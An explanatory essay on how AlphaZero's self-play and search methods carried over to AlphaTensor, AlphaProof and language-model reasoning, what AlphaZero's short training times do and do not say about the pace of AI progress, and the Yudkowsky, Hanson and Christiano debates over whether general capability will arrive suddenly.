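AlphaZero's method can also work without an opponent if someone can restate the problem as a game. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues at DeepMind did this for matrix multiplication with AlphaTensor, in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (2022).

The ordinary way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications. Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven in 1969, and applying his trick twice multiplies 4×4 matrices with 49. AlphaTensor searches for better recipes with a single-player game:

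1. The starting position is a three-dimensional block of numbers that encodes the matrix multiplication. For 4×4 matrices it is 16×16×16, with 64 ones and zeros everywhere else.
2. A move consists of three lists of numbers. The program multiplies them together to make another block and subtracts it from the position.
3. The game ends when every number is zero. Each move corresponds to one multiplication, so a shorter game is a faster algorithm.

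The program loses one point for every move and can check a solution exactly. But there can be more than 10¹² possible moves, so AlphaTensor considers only a sample of them, as Sampled MuZero does. Winning by chance is almost impossible, so the team created practice problems by adding up random moves to make a block whose solution they already knew.

To build AlphaTensor, which looks for ways to multiply matrices using fewer multiplications, DeepMind kept AlphaZero's search and training loop, but people had to supply the game, the practice problems and a network designed for blocks of numbers. In arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1, AlphaTensor found a method that multiplies 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications and one that multiplies 5×5 matrices with 96. Within days, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer started from AlphaTensor's 5×5 solution and reduced the 96 to 95.

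AlphaProof, the DeepMind system in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, needed less help stating each problem as a game. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step. The position is the list of statements still to be proved, a move is a line of Lean, and completing the proof wins the game.

A line of a proof can be almost any text, so AlphaProof has no fixed set of moves and relies on a language model to suggest plausible ones. Mathematics also has no opponent that improves at the same rate as the learner, so AlphaProof practised on millions of problems that another model had translated from ordinary language into Lean. Some translations were wrong, but a false statement is still useful because the system can try to disprove it.

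For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generates millions of variants and trains on them before it tries again. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad it solved three of the six problems, including the one that contestants found hardest. Together with a separate geometry system, it earned a silver-medal score. People translated the contest problems into Lean by hand. Some solutions took days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

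### Where tree search failed

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried to apply AlphaZero's method to reasoning in ordinary language and reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that the attempt failed. Its researchers broke answers into steps, used a value network to guide a tree search over possible next steps, and trained both that network and the language model on the answers the search found.

An attempt to apply AlphaZero's method to text ran into two problems. A piece of text has far more possible continuations than a chess position, and when the researchers limited the number, the search got stuck on poor ones. Training a network to judge a half-finished argument was also hard, and the whole method depends on that judgement. Search improved answers when this value network had been trained beforehand, but AlphaZero's loop, in which search and the network improve each other, did not work. The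 researchers said that others might still succeed.

Plain reinforcement learning worked much better. The model writes several complete answers to a question with a known answer, and a program checks each result. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, by amounts that depend on these weights.

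DeepSeek's R1-Zero model, which had already learned from a vast amount of human text, raised its score on a hard American school mathematics contest from about 16% to more than 70%.

This assigns credit crudely, because a brilliant step and a pointless one in the same answer get the same weight. According to the notes to an interview with the researcher Eric Jang on the Dwarkesh Podcast, AlphaGo's search suggested a better move at every turn, while plain reinforcement learning has to work out which of more than 100,000 tokens led to the right answer.

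AlphaProof's success with tree search suggests that the difference is the checker. Lean works out the exact state of the proof after every line and rejects invalid lines, much as the rules of chess fix each position and forbid illegal moves. Ordinary text has no exact states, so only the final answer is easy to check. Even without such a checker, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in ordinary language.

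### Learning rules found by machine

In all these cases, people designed the rule that turns experience into changes to the weights. Some researchers now automate the design of this rule. Oh (2020) reported in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that a learning rule discovered entirely on toy problems could train agents to non-trivial scores on Atari.

Oh and colleagues scaled up this idea for Disco57. In AlphaZero, a formula says how wrong each prediction is. In their system, a second network does this job, and a search adjusts it:

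1. Hundreds of agents play in different domains, and each one learns with the same rule.
2. The program measures how well the agents do and calculates how a small change to the rule would have affected their rewards.
3. It changes the rule in the direction that helps, and the agents carry on learning.

The agents also make extra predictions whose meaning nobody specified in advance. Some turned out to predict large rewards or changes in how varied the agent's behaviour would be.

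Without changes, Disco57 also trained good agents outside Atari, in ProcGen (16 video games with random levels) and DMLab-30 (30 tasks from DeepMind Lab). The team then added these to the Atari games to discover a new rule, Disco103. They tested both rules on three domains they had not used to discover either one: the survival game *Crafter*, *NetHack* and the box-pushing puzzle *Sokoban*. Discovery on more varied domains produced stronger rules, which is some evidence that a learning method can become more general with more computation. As with AlphaZero, each new agent starts from random weights.

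In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite the code of three standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Most of the rewritten programs got only a short test, and a few finalists got full training runs. The best program beat the starting one on all 26 task-algorithm pairs.

The gain depended on the starting code. With the team's own basic code for SAC, an algorithm for continuous control, the median gain was about 40%. With stronger public code, it was 2.6% across nine tasks, and on two of those tasks the gain was under 1% and much smaller than the differences between runs. These figures are probably a little high, because Li and colleagues chose each winner by its score over three final runs and reported that same score, which favored lucky programs.

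Nearly all the best SAC programs the machine discovered limited the influence of very large errors, as statisticians have done since the 1960s. When the team tested four of the programs on eight new tasks each, three outperformed the starting code on six or seven tasks. The fourth did so on only two, because it contained fixed step counts that suited its original task.

*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of discovering rules and found a similar trade-off. Neural-network rules often did well where they were discovered and less well elsewhere. Rules that a language model wrote as code tended to carry over better, probably because they stayed close to the human algorithm they started from. The code rules also needed a good starting algorithm, and some needed a learning rate tuned for each domain. When a rule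 had about a dozen inputs, the language model's versions mostly failed. The team ran each discovery process only once, so these comparisons are tentative.

So far, machine discovery seems to produce rules that work across a family of similar tasks, but people still have to choose the family, build the simulators and define the reward.

### Did each new domain take less work?

| Case | Missing property | What people added | What carried over | Result |
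|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar (2019) | Full information, few actions | Human games, a league of opponents | Self-play, policy and value networks | Above 99.8% of ranked StarCraft II players |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | Full information, short games | Hand-written rewards, scripts, fewer heroes | Self-play from random weights | Beat the Dota 2 world champions |
| AlphaTensor (2022) | An opponent, few actions | A game that encodes the problem, practice problems with known solutions | AlphaZero's search and training loop | Faster ways to multiply some matrices |
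| Student of Games (2023) | Full information | Beliefs, regret-based search | Self-play, guided search | Strong at four games, weaker than AlphaZero at chess and Go |
| Dreamer (2025) | Frequent rewards, a small world | A model that reconstructs images, rescaling | Planning with a learned model, fixed settings | Over 150 tasks, diamonds in *Minecraft* |
| AlphaProof (2025) | An opponent, a fixed set of actions | A language model, translated problems, practice on variants | AlphaZero-style search, exact checking | Three of six Olympiad problems |
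| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Exact positions, a fixed set of actions | Earlier training on human text | Learning from a clear score, without tree search | Large gains in mathematics |
| Ataraxos (2026) | Full information, on a huge scale | Damped self-play, a network that guesses hidden pieces | Self-play from random weights, search during play | Superhuman Stratego |

Moving these methods from one game to another seems to have become easier. Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars, while earlier Stratego projects had spent millions, and Dreamer collected diamonds in *Minecraft* with its default settings. This is partly because later teams knew which ideas had failed. OpenAI, for example, was able to rerun its Dota project in two months. Later projects also built faster simulators or simplified the controls.

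A trend is harder to see outside games. Plaat writes that even chess, Atari and Go required "surprisingly diverse techniques", and the additions in the table are at least as varied. Most of the remaining human work is turning a problem into something a learning method can practise on. Lean made this possible for a large part of mathematics, but few other fields have anything similar. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems for which someone can build a fast, accurate simulator.

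The published record also leaves out most failures, because researchers rarely write papers about domains where their method didn't work and journal editors rarely want them. DeepSeek's account of its failed tree search is an exception, and it appeared in a paper about a success. Marcus could only guess whether DeepMind had tried DQN on Go. If laboratories abandoned many other domains, adding a domain takes more work than these cases suggest, and the apparent fall in effort could partly reflect which problems researchers chose to attempt.

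## What do training times of a few hours say about pace?

Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero passed Stockfish after 4 hours of training, Elmo after less than 2, and AlphaGo Lee, the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, after 8. These figures sound like a measure of how fast AI is improving. To judge whether they are, it helps to separate four lengths of time:

- The training run is how long the computers took to produce the final system.
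- Practice is the amount of play inside that run, converted to years at a human pace.
- Research is how long people worked on the method before the run started.
- The crossing time is the number of calendar years between the first program that played like a human beginner and the first that outplayed the best human.

AlphaZero's full chess training run took 9 hours, but in that time it got the equivalent of about 12,000 years of practice. The research behind it took more than two years at DeepMind alone, and earlier machines had needed at least 40 years to cross the range of human skill at chess.

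### Four hours on 5,000 chips

AlphaZero's training was short because a lot of hardware worked at once. While 64 of Google's second-generation chips trained the networks, 5,000 first-generation chips played the games. For the four hours it took to pass Stockfish, the self-play alone comes to

4 hours × 5,000 chips = 20,000 chip-hours

20,000 ÷ 8,760 hours in a year ≈ 2.3 chip-years

Self-play games are independent of one another, so thousands of chips can play them at the same time. A single chip would have needed more than two years to play the same games with the same algorithm. AlphaZero's four-hour training time therefore depends as much on how many chips DeepMind had as on how well it learns.

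| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to pass the earlier program | 4 hours | Under 2 hours | 8 hours |
| Training steps by then | 300,000 | 110,000 | 165,000 |
| Full run of 700,000 steps | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Self-play chip-years in the full run | 5.1 | 6.8 | 19.4 |
| Games in the full run | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Years of practice at ten games a day | 12,000 | 6,600 | 5,800 |

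These figures come from the preprint. VentureBeat reports the same times for chess and shogi in the final paper, but 13 days for Go, about nine times as long as in the preprint. The 8 hours taken to surpass AlphaGo Lee come from the preprint's shorter Go run, so that figure is the least reliable of the three famous numbers. Silver and colleagues also note that AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero eventually trained for 100 times as long, and that they did not repeat this effort.

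### Thousands of years of practice

The conversion for chess is simple:

44,000,000 games ÷ (10 games a day × 365 days) ≈ 12,000 years

AlphaZero passed Stockfish 43% of the way through its training steps. If it played games at a steady rate, it had played about 19 million by then, or 5,200 years' worth.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of researchers, estimates that Lee Sedol has played about 50,000 games of Go in his life. That is ten games a day for nearly 14 years, which seems a reasonable pace for a professional. AlphaZero played 21 million games, about 420 times as many. The 50,000 is a rough guess, but even if it is far off, AlphaZero played many times more games than he has.

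The 41 years of play that Agent57 needed at *Skiing* come from a similar sum, since the console shows 60 frames a second:

78,000,000,000 frames ÷ 60 = 1.3 billion seconds ≈ 361,000 hours ≈ 41 years

*Skiing* was the extreme case, at about 180,000 times the human tester's two hours of play. Even the 5 billion frames that were enough for 51 of the games equal about 2.6 years of play per game.

Comparisons like these exaggerate how slowly the programs learn, because people start with prior knowledge. A new Atari player already knows what a ladder or a road is, and a Go professional has studied games that other people played over centuries. AlphaZero and Agent57 started without such knowledge. Still, the amount of practice matters a lot when a domain has no simulator.

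If choosing actions and updating the network took no time, one Atari emulator running at 6,000 frames a second could produce 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play at normal speed, in 150 days. With 256 emulators, it would take 14 hours. A warehouse robot can't speed up its own arm in this way, so one robot would need 41 years to get the same amount of practice.

### The work before the run

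The four hours don't include the work of developing AlphaZero's method, which was finished before training began. Most of the method came from work on Go that David Silver and others had started publishing by 2015.

Researchers had also been trying to make programs learn chess for a long time. Silver and colleagues list several earlier attempts:

- NeuroChess (1995) judged positions with a neural network that received 175 handcrafted features. It won 13% of its games against GnuChess, a conventional program.
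- KnightCap (2000) reached human master level, but people had set the starting values of its pieces.
- Meep (2009) learned from self-play, starting from random weights, and beat international masters in 13 of 15 games.
- Giraffe (2015), by Matthew Lai, who later worked on AlphaZero, played about as well as an international master.
- DeepChess (2016) learned from human games and reached the level of a strong grandmaster.

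The chess programs before AlphaZero that learned how to evaluate positions all used alpha-beta search with extensions that people had designed. Even with this strong conventional search to build on, it took about two decades to get from NeuroChess to AlphaZero.

Papers rarely report how much longer the research takes than the final run. OpenAI's Dota project is an exception. Its ten months of training and redesign were five times as long as the rerun with the finished design, and they don't include the earlier research that OpenAI built on.

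### How long did machines take to cross the human range?

Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, and shogi programs beat human champions shortly before AlphaZero. AlphaZero went from random play to surpassing every human player in a few hours, but other programs were already superhuman in all three games.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has estimated the original crossing times by counting the years from when a program first reached beginner level to when one first surpassed the best human. Its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts the count in 1957, when a program apparently played at about 800 Elo. That date comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which gives no source.

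AI Impacts ends the chess crossing in 2006, not 1997, because winning one match doesn't show that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall. In 2006 the program Rybka was rated 2902, above Garry Kasparov's 2851, the highest human rating at the time. By this measure the crossing took 49 years, or 40 if Deep Blue's win counts. The ratings come from separate lists for computers and people, so the later date is also approximate.

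The evidence for the other tasks is weaker:

- Go: Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relies on informed guesses about early programs, which seldom played in human tournaments. The result is only a lower limit.
- Draughts: AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) calls its own data somewhat unreliable. Part of its evidence that a 1956 program played at beginner level is that IBM's share price reportedly rose after a demonstration. The program Chinook became champion in 1994 when Marion Tinsley withdrew through illness after six draws, and it never beat him.
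- StarCraft: Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, takes the starting date from private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The estimate starts with the original game and ends with AlphaStar beating a strong professional, who was not the world's best, at StarCraft II.
- Photographs: AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) covers the task of naming what a photograph shows, with five guesses allowed. The "beginners" were five people, who took the test themselves and had a median score of 81%. The top of the range was one trained annotator, who got 94.9% right.

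| Task | Beginner level | Best human level | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 years |
| English draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 years |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 21 years |
| Naming photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |

An independent project, *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, began with the same question but changed direction, partly because researchers had compared some programs only with experts. This probably explains why the list is short and consists mostly of games.

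Machines may have crossed the range of human skill at labeling photographs so quickly because hardly anyone trains to do it. The top of that range is one annotator with some practice, so it is much narrower than the range in chess, which ends at Kasparov. The crossing time therefore depends on both how hard people have worked at the task and how fast machines improve.

The averages also hide sudden jumps. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) describes Go programs as going from strong amateur to superhuman within a few months. This is compatible with AI Impacts' figure of more than 30 years because Go programs spent most of that time below strong amateur level before a new method quickly took them the rest of the way. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, included Go among the games where programs had improved gradually and thought they were getting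 close to the best humans, 14 months before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

The best human performance can also improve. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) used KataGo to judge 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. Move quality changed little for 66 years, then rose substantially after AlphaGo's victory. Go programs are too far ahead for this improvement to matter, but a similar one could matter in a task where machines have only just caught up with people.

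AI Impacts has no estimate for Atari, but seven years passed between the first DQN paper in 2013 and Agent57 in 2020. Agent57 came sooner than experts had expected. AI researchers surveyed in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017) forecast that AI would take 8.8 years to beat professional testers at all Atari games, and Agent57 appeared about three years after the survey was published.

But in those seven years, agents crossed only the lower part of the human range, up to the tester's modest scores. In 2025, twelve years after DQN, they still hadn't crossed the rest, up to the world records.

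### What do savings in data and computing change?

After AlphaZero, researchers found ways to reach similar results with much less computation. In Go, ELF OpenGo, an early replication of AlphaZero, needed thousands of GPUs for two weeks. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reports that KataGo surpassed it after 19 days on fewer than 30. Wang and colleagues give KataGo's total as 513 GPU-days, equivalent to 27 GPUs for 19 days. If ELF OpenGo used 2,000 GPUs, its total was 28,000 GPU-days, or 55 times as much, which is close to Wu's estimate of a 50-fold reduction.

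KataGo's run lasted about 13 times as long as AlphaZero's 34-hour Go run in the preprint, yet it used about a fourteenth of the chip time. The comparison is rough because the chips differed, but it shows that the length of a run is a poor measure of its efficiency.

Part of KataGo's saving comes from how it divides its search. Each game of Go, however long, gives the value network only one result to learn from. To finish more games, KataGo plays many moves after a quick search and runs the full search on only a fraction of moves, which supply good targets for the policy. It also learns to predict which player will own each point on the board.

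Wu expects that much of the speedup could transfer to other problems, but some of it depends on knowledge of Go. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) cautions that the best way to divide the computation depends on the game, since chess may benefit more from extra searched positions than from extra finished games. KataGo's developers later used over 15,000 GPU-days, about 29 times the original total, to train stronger networks.

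For Atari, researchers mostly measure such savings on Atari 100k, with its limit of about two hours of play per game.

Several agents now beat the human tester on average with this budget, but not in the typical game. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) compares six agents, whose mean scores range from 125% to 157% and medians from 37% to 71%.

A few easy games account for the difference. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) names *Breakout*, *Boxing* and *Krull* as games that inflate the mean. *NASDAQ* (2026) gives Dreamer, for example, 82 points at *Boxing*, where the reference scores in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) are 0.1 for random play and 12.1 for the human:

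(82 − 0.1) / (12.1 − 0.1) ≈ 680%

By the same calculation, Dreamer reached 13% in *Alien*. In *Freeway* it scored zero, because random actions almost never get the chicken across the road within the budget.

Hard exploration games still take far more play. Lintunen and Machado allow 200 million frames for each game. MEME needed 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play, though that is far less than Agent57's 41 years.

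Machines had outplayed the best Go players before KataGo existed, so efficiency gains like these couldn't have made that happen sooner. They can help with later domains, though. Runs that need less compute let researchers try more ideas in a year, and a method that learns from two hours of play might be able to learn from a real machine instead of a simulator. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) lists learning from few examples among the remaining human strengths.

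### Which of these times bears on general capability?

The length of a training run is the weakest evidence of pace, because a laboratory can shorten it by buying more chips. The amount of practice is more useful, but mainly for judging which domains a method can reach, since most kinds of work have no simulator that can supply thousands of years of experience. Research time is directly relevant to pace, but it is hard to measure because each project builds on earlier ones.

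The crossing time is the most relevant of the four because it includes the research, the failures and the wait for better hardware. It measures the progress of the whole field rather than how quickly one finished method can repeat a result.

Grace argued in 2015 that if narrow systems usually take decades to go from the bottom to the top of the human range, general AI will probably take some time to progress from doing minimum-wage work to doing AI research. Combining many skills that each improve gradually, at different times, shouldn't produce a sudden jump in overall ability.

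She also gave reasons this might be wrong. Board games resemble one another, so they could all be exceptions. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of computing power, while she estimated, very roughly, that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300. Crossing the human range in chess, about 2,080 points on AI Impacts' figures, would take 35 to 70 doublings at the first rate and about seven at the second. If general AI gains as much from scale as she estimated brains would, it could cross the human range much faster than chess programs did.

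A commenter on her post raised what seems a more serious problem. Chess champions differ from beginners mostly because of years of training, so the gap between them doesn't show how widely people differ in general ability. Comparing people with the same training would be a better basis for predicting the pace of general AI.

A more direct approach is to measure how long systems that already do many tasks take to go from average to expert human performance. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* puts language models and people on a single scale built from technical and scientific benchmarks. On this scale, the best models passed average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025. This took about three years, compared with decades for chess and Go.

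This is better evidence about general capability than anything in AlphaZero's training log. But the analysis was run both with and without benchmarks designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, because those benchmarks don't fit a single scale of difficulty. The three-year figure therefore describes a set of technical tests, and crossing times for the rest of the work people do could be much longer.

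## Does a general learning method mean that general capability will come quickly?

In October 2017, two months before the AlphaZero preprint, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that DeepMind's Go programs were evidence that AI in general could improve very suddenly. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI. Since 2008 he had been debating the economist Robin Hanson about a scenario he calls FOOM, in which one AI system becomes far more capable than everything else within weeks or hours. Hanson expected AI to improve more like an economy, through many contributions from many firms.

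### The argument over AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, starts from how simple AlphaGo Zero was. The original AlphaGo used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and it learned partly from human games. AlphaGo Zero used a single network, learned without human games, and was stronger. As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson thought that a mind's architecture, or basic design, matters less than accumulated knowledge and specialised parts. But people had accumulated knowledge of Go for centuries, and DeepMind built a better player without using any of it.

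Yudkowsky also thought that DeepMind shouldn't have been able to get so far ahead if Hanson were right. If adapting AI to a domain takes components that many companies develop and sell to each other, one laboratory can't get far ahead of the others by simplifying its own program.

In about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. Yudkowsky's main argument for FOOM had been self-improvement, in which an AI that is good at AI research builds a better AI, which builds a better one still. Go programs improved this quickly without doing that, so he concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM".

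Yudkowsky anticipated two obvious objections, that AlphaGo Zero is not a general AI and that Go is a closed world in which a program can practise against itself. He replied to the second that human players had the same closed world and still took centuries to develop their play. He added that if Hanson wanted to argue that real problems are different because they depend on facts that are hard to learn, Hanson should write that assumption down so that people could look for evidence against it. Yudkowsky also admitted that he hadn't predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against its speed, but he claimed that events surprised him less than they should have surprised Hanson.

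Hanson replied that the question is how fast one system's abilities could grow compared with the rest of the world's, over a range of tasks about as wide as the economy. Computer science already has many simple, general tools that outperform people in many domains. A sorting algorithm orders a list better than anyone can, and linear regression makes superhuman predictions using little more than matrix inversion. Together, these tools haven't come close to general AI. AlphaGo Zero is another such tool, and Hanson saw no reason to think it was the last one needed for general AI.

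He accepted that architecture matters a lot within a simple tool. His claim was about large systems, which people usually build by combining simple tools in complicated ways. Most of the work in building them is managing the complications. The useful evidence would therefore be how complicated the strongest broad systems turn out to be. AlphaGo Zero's simplicity is hardly evidence, because it only plays Go.

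Hanson had made a related argument when AlphaGo first succeeded. A single secret innovation can put one firm's product far ahead, but it barely affects a nation's economy, which combines the work of many thousands of teams. He compared a Go program to a product, but thought an AI that could do nearly all the mental work in an economy would be more like a nation, so he expected it to improve more steadily. If AI innovations were unusually large and general, he wanted to see a dataset of software projects that showed it.

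I think the comparison with sorting understates what AlphaGo Zero did, because somebody has to turn a problem into a list before a sorting algorithm is any use, while DeepMind's method produced the skill itself from the rules. A reader of Hanson's reply made a similar point, that the new design had replaced a complicated mixture of Go-specific tools instead of adding another one. Another reader proposed a fair test of the dispute, which was whether AI systems would keep getting more capable over many years without getting more complicated, and a single Go program couldn't settle that.

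### Did Go move fast because few people had tried?

In 2021 Yudkowsky took up the argument with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Christiano expected AI to change the world enormously, but through improvements that build on one another rather than a sudden leap from useless to overwhelming. He attributed the jump in Go to how little effort had gone into it before. Progress had depended on individual programmers until a large laboratory brought a team and a lot of hardware, and he thought such a sudden increase in effort should produce a sudden increase in results.

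He did not deny that there was a jump. His estimate of its size went roughly like this:

- Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year.
- By 2017, DeepMind's best program was about 3,200 points above the level of 2012. At the old pace, that is 3,200 ÷ 200 = 16 years of progress.
- Only five years had passed, so DeepMind was about 11 years ahead of schedule.
- More powerful hardware during play accounts for at least two of those years, and ratings based on self-play exaggerate the differences between strong programs.

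Christiano had first done this calculation in handicap stones, the traditional measure of strength in Go, and got about six years. Yudkowsky objected that someone might have chosen stones in hindsight because they made the history look smooth. Christiano answered that his graph dated from 2014, but he redid the calculation in Elo and settled on about ten years, a bigger jump than he had first claimed.

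Forecasts from the time also suggest that AlphaGo's success was a surprise. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom extrapolated the existing trend and thought Go programs might beat the world champion in about a decade, but it took two years. Most of the surprise had worn off before the match with Lee Sedol, by which time DeepMind had announced AlphaGo's win over the European champion, Fan Hui. Yudkowsky remembered expert forecasters giving AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee, but a reader found that two forecasting sites had put it at about 65% shortly before the first game.

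Christiano's general view is that large jumps are rare when many people are working on a problem and making steady progress, and that many people will work on a problem if it is worth a lot of money. General AI would be worth more than almost anything else, so by the time it is close, many people should be working on it and should already have made the easy improvements.

AlphaZero provides a rough test of the first part, because it applied the same method to three games with very different histories. In chess, where people had refined programs for decades, it finished about 50 Elo points ahead of Stockfish in the 2018 matches. In shogi it won about 91% of games against Elmo, a lead of about 400 points. In Go, DeepMind's programs were years ahead of everyone else's. The jump seems to shrink as earlier effort grows, as Christiano's explanation predicts. This evidence is suggestive at best,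 because it covers only three games and frequent draws in chess compress any lead.

Yudkowsky answered that gradual progress in the ingredients doesn't guarantee gradual progress in the results. AlphaGo used mostly known techniques and still broke the trend. A nuclear pile just below the critical point produces little energy, but a small increase past that point can start a runaway reaction. His favourite example was human evolution. Chimpanzees share nearly all of our brain design, but they don't have a tenth of our technology. Christiano thought this example was misleading because evolution was never selecting for the ability to do science. AI developers do select for usefulness, so he expected them to find and sell the intermediate versions.

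Yudkowsky also expected regulation and slow adoption to stop half-general AI from earning much, in which case the crucial system could be a prototype from an area with little investment. Christiano expected trillions of dollars to flow into the technology before such a system appeared.

Christiano conceded that progress would be extremely fast if AI systems improved AI the way AlphaZero improved at games. The two sides largely agreed about what happened in Go but disagreed about whether the last stretch before general AI will look like Go in 2014, which hardly anyone was working on, or like chess in 2017, which people had been working on for half a century.

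### EfficientZero as a test case

EfficientZero, the version of MuZero that learned Atari games from about two hours of play, appeared during this discussion. Yudkowsky suggested that it might falsify Christiano's view outright. He saw it as a large jump in the part of AI research he considered closest to general intelligence, on games that DeepMind itself had worked on.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, first asked how large the jump was. EfficientZero's mean and median scores were 2.7 and 2.8 times the previous best. Yudkowsky replied that a ratio of scores doesn't mean much and that the useful number is how much more practice the older method would need to catch up. That is a better measure, but nobody had the figure. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that the data-efficient version of MuZero would need about four times as much practice.

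Christiano accepted a factor of four for the sake of argument and compared it with earlier gains. He guessed that the best method two years earlier had been a fourfold improvement and MuZero a twofold one. Gains of four, two and four in successive years look like progress in a small, fast-moving field. He added that DeepMind hadn't designed MuZero for such small amounts of data. The best method with so little data had been SPR, which came from a much smaller academic group. It learned to predict its own future hidden states but didn't search. EfficientZero combined that kind of prediction with MuZero's search, and he thought people in the area would have expected the combination to work.

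Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, pressed Christiano on why DeepMind hadn't made the advance itself. DeepMind had worked on Atari for years and presumably cared about learning from less data. Ngo argued that if it had still left a fourfold gain for somebody else to find, people don't reliably find easy gains, even on problems they consider steps towards general AI. Yudkowsky drew the same lesson, that the decisive advance could also come in an area everyone had neglected for two years. Christiano replied that learning Atari games in two hours has almost no economic value and probably wasn't a priority even at DeepMind. He said he would be surprised if the method became crucial to, for example, useful robots.

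EfficientZero is weak evidence for either side. Christiano would have given it a probability of about 10%, and, as he said, one such event can't refute him. But in the exchange he had to state that his view depends on general AI coming out of heavily funded mainstream work.

So far this assumption has held up. The most general systems today are language models, which come from the most heavily funded part of the field. Yudkowsky's guess about which research was closest to general intelligence looks wrong. DeepSeek's attempt to apply AlphaZero's search to reasoning in ordinary language failed.

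### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, instead attributes the success of simple methods to their ability to use more computation. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that can do this have far outperformed methods that build in human knowledge.

He describes a recurring pattern in which researchers build what they know into a program, and it improves at first but then levels off. A rival method based on search or learning then overtakes it by using far more computation. Researchers keep making this mistake because computing power gets much cheaper over slightly more time than a typical project lasts. Within one project the computing budget looks fixed, so adding knowledge seems to be the only way to improve.

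His examples are the following:

- Chess: the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game.
- Go: researchers spent years trying to avoid search by using human knowledge, until search and self-play at large scale made that work irrelevant.
- Speech recognition: in a competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract.
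- Vision: hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes gave way to neural networks that learn their own.

Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only methods for discovering things, not what people have already discovered. AlphaZero fits this advice well, and Sutton agrees with Yudkowsky on the value of human knowledge.

Sutton's essay, however, gives little reason to expect general methods to win soon. The winning methods it describes need enormous amounts of computation, and they had to wait until computing was cheap enough. Search beat the best human at chess about 20 years before it did so at Go. Statistical methods won at speech recognition in the 1970s but took decades to dominate the rest of language processing. If this history is a guide, general methods will win eventually, at a pace that depends on the price of computing.

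The essay also sets no time limit, so it is hard to say what would count against it. In chess, more than eight years after AlphaZero, Stockfish still beats Leela with a search that people have refined for that one game. Sutton could reply that a learned evaluation has already replaced Stockfish's handwritten one, and that a learned method will eventually replace the search too. That may happen, but a forecast with no deadline isn't much help in judging how quickly general capability will come.

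### The inference in four steps

The popular version of Yudkowsky's argument, which is less careful than his own, runs as follows:

1. One simple method has mastered several domains.
2. Those domains are representative of the rest.
3. What matters is how general the method is, not how narrow each trained system is.
4. Therefore general capability will come quickly.

The claim that one simple method has mastered several domains is mostly true, as AlphaZero and Dreamer show. People built more into each method than "simple" suggests, and "mastered" is too strong for some of the Atari results, but neither qualification weakens the argument much.

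It is much more doubtful that the domains are representative. The 57 Atari games share a console, a joystick and a running score, so they provide far less evidence about the rest of the world than 57 independent domains would. Nearly all the successes also depend on a clear score and a simulator that takes little compute to run, and most work lacks these. The later successes outside games, such as AlphaProof, do make the set of domains more representative.

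A good argument supports the claim that the method's generality matters more than the system's narrowness. People can design cars even though no part of the brain evolved for designing cars. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a blog post comparing the two men's predictions with events, quotes Yudkowsky making this comparison. The brain is a general learner, and each person's skills are what their brain has learned. If a laboratory has a learner like that, it shouldn't matter that any one system it produces plays only chess.

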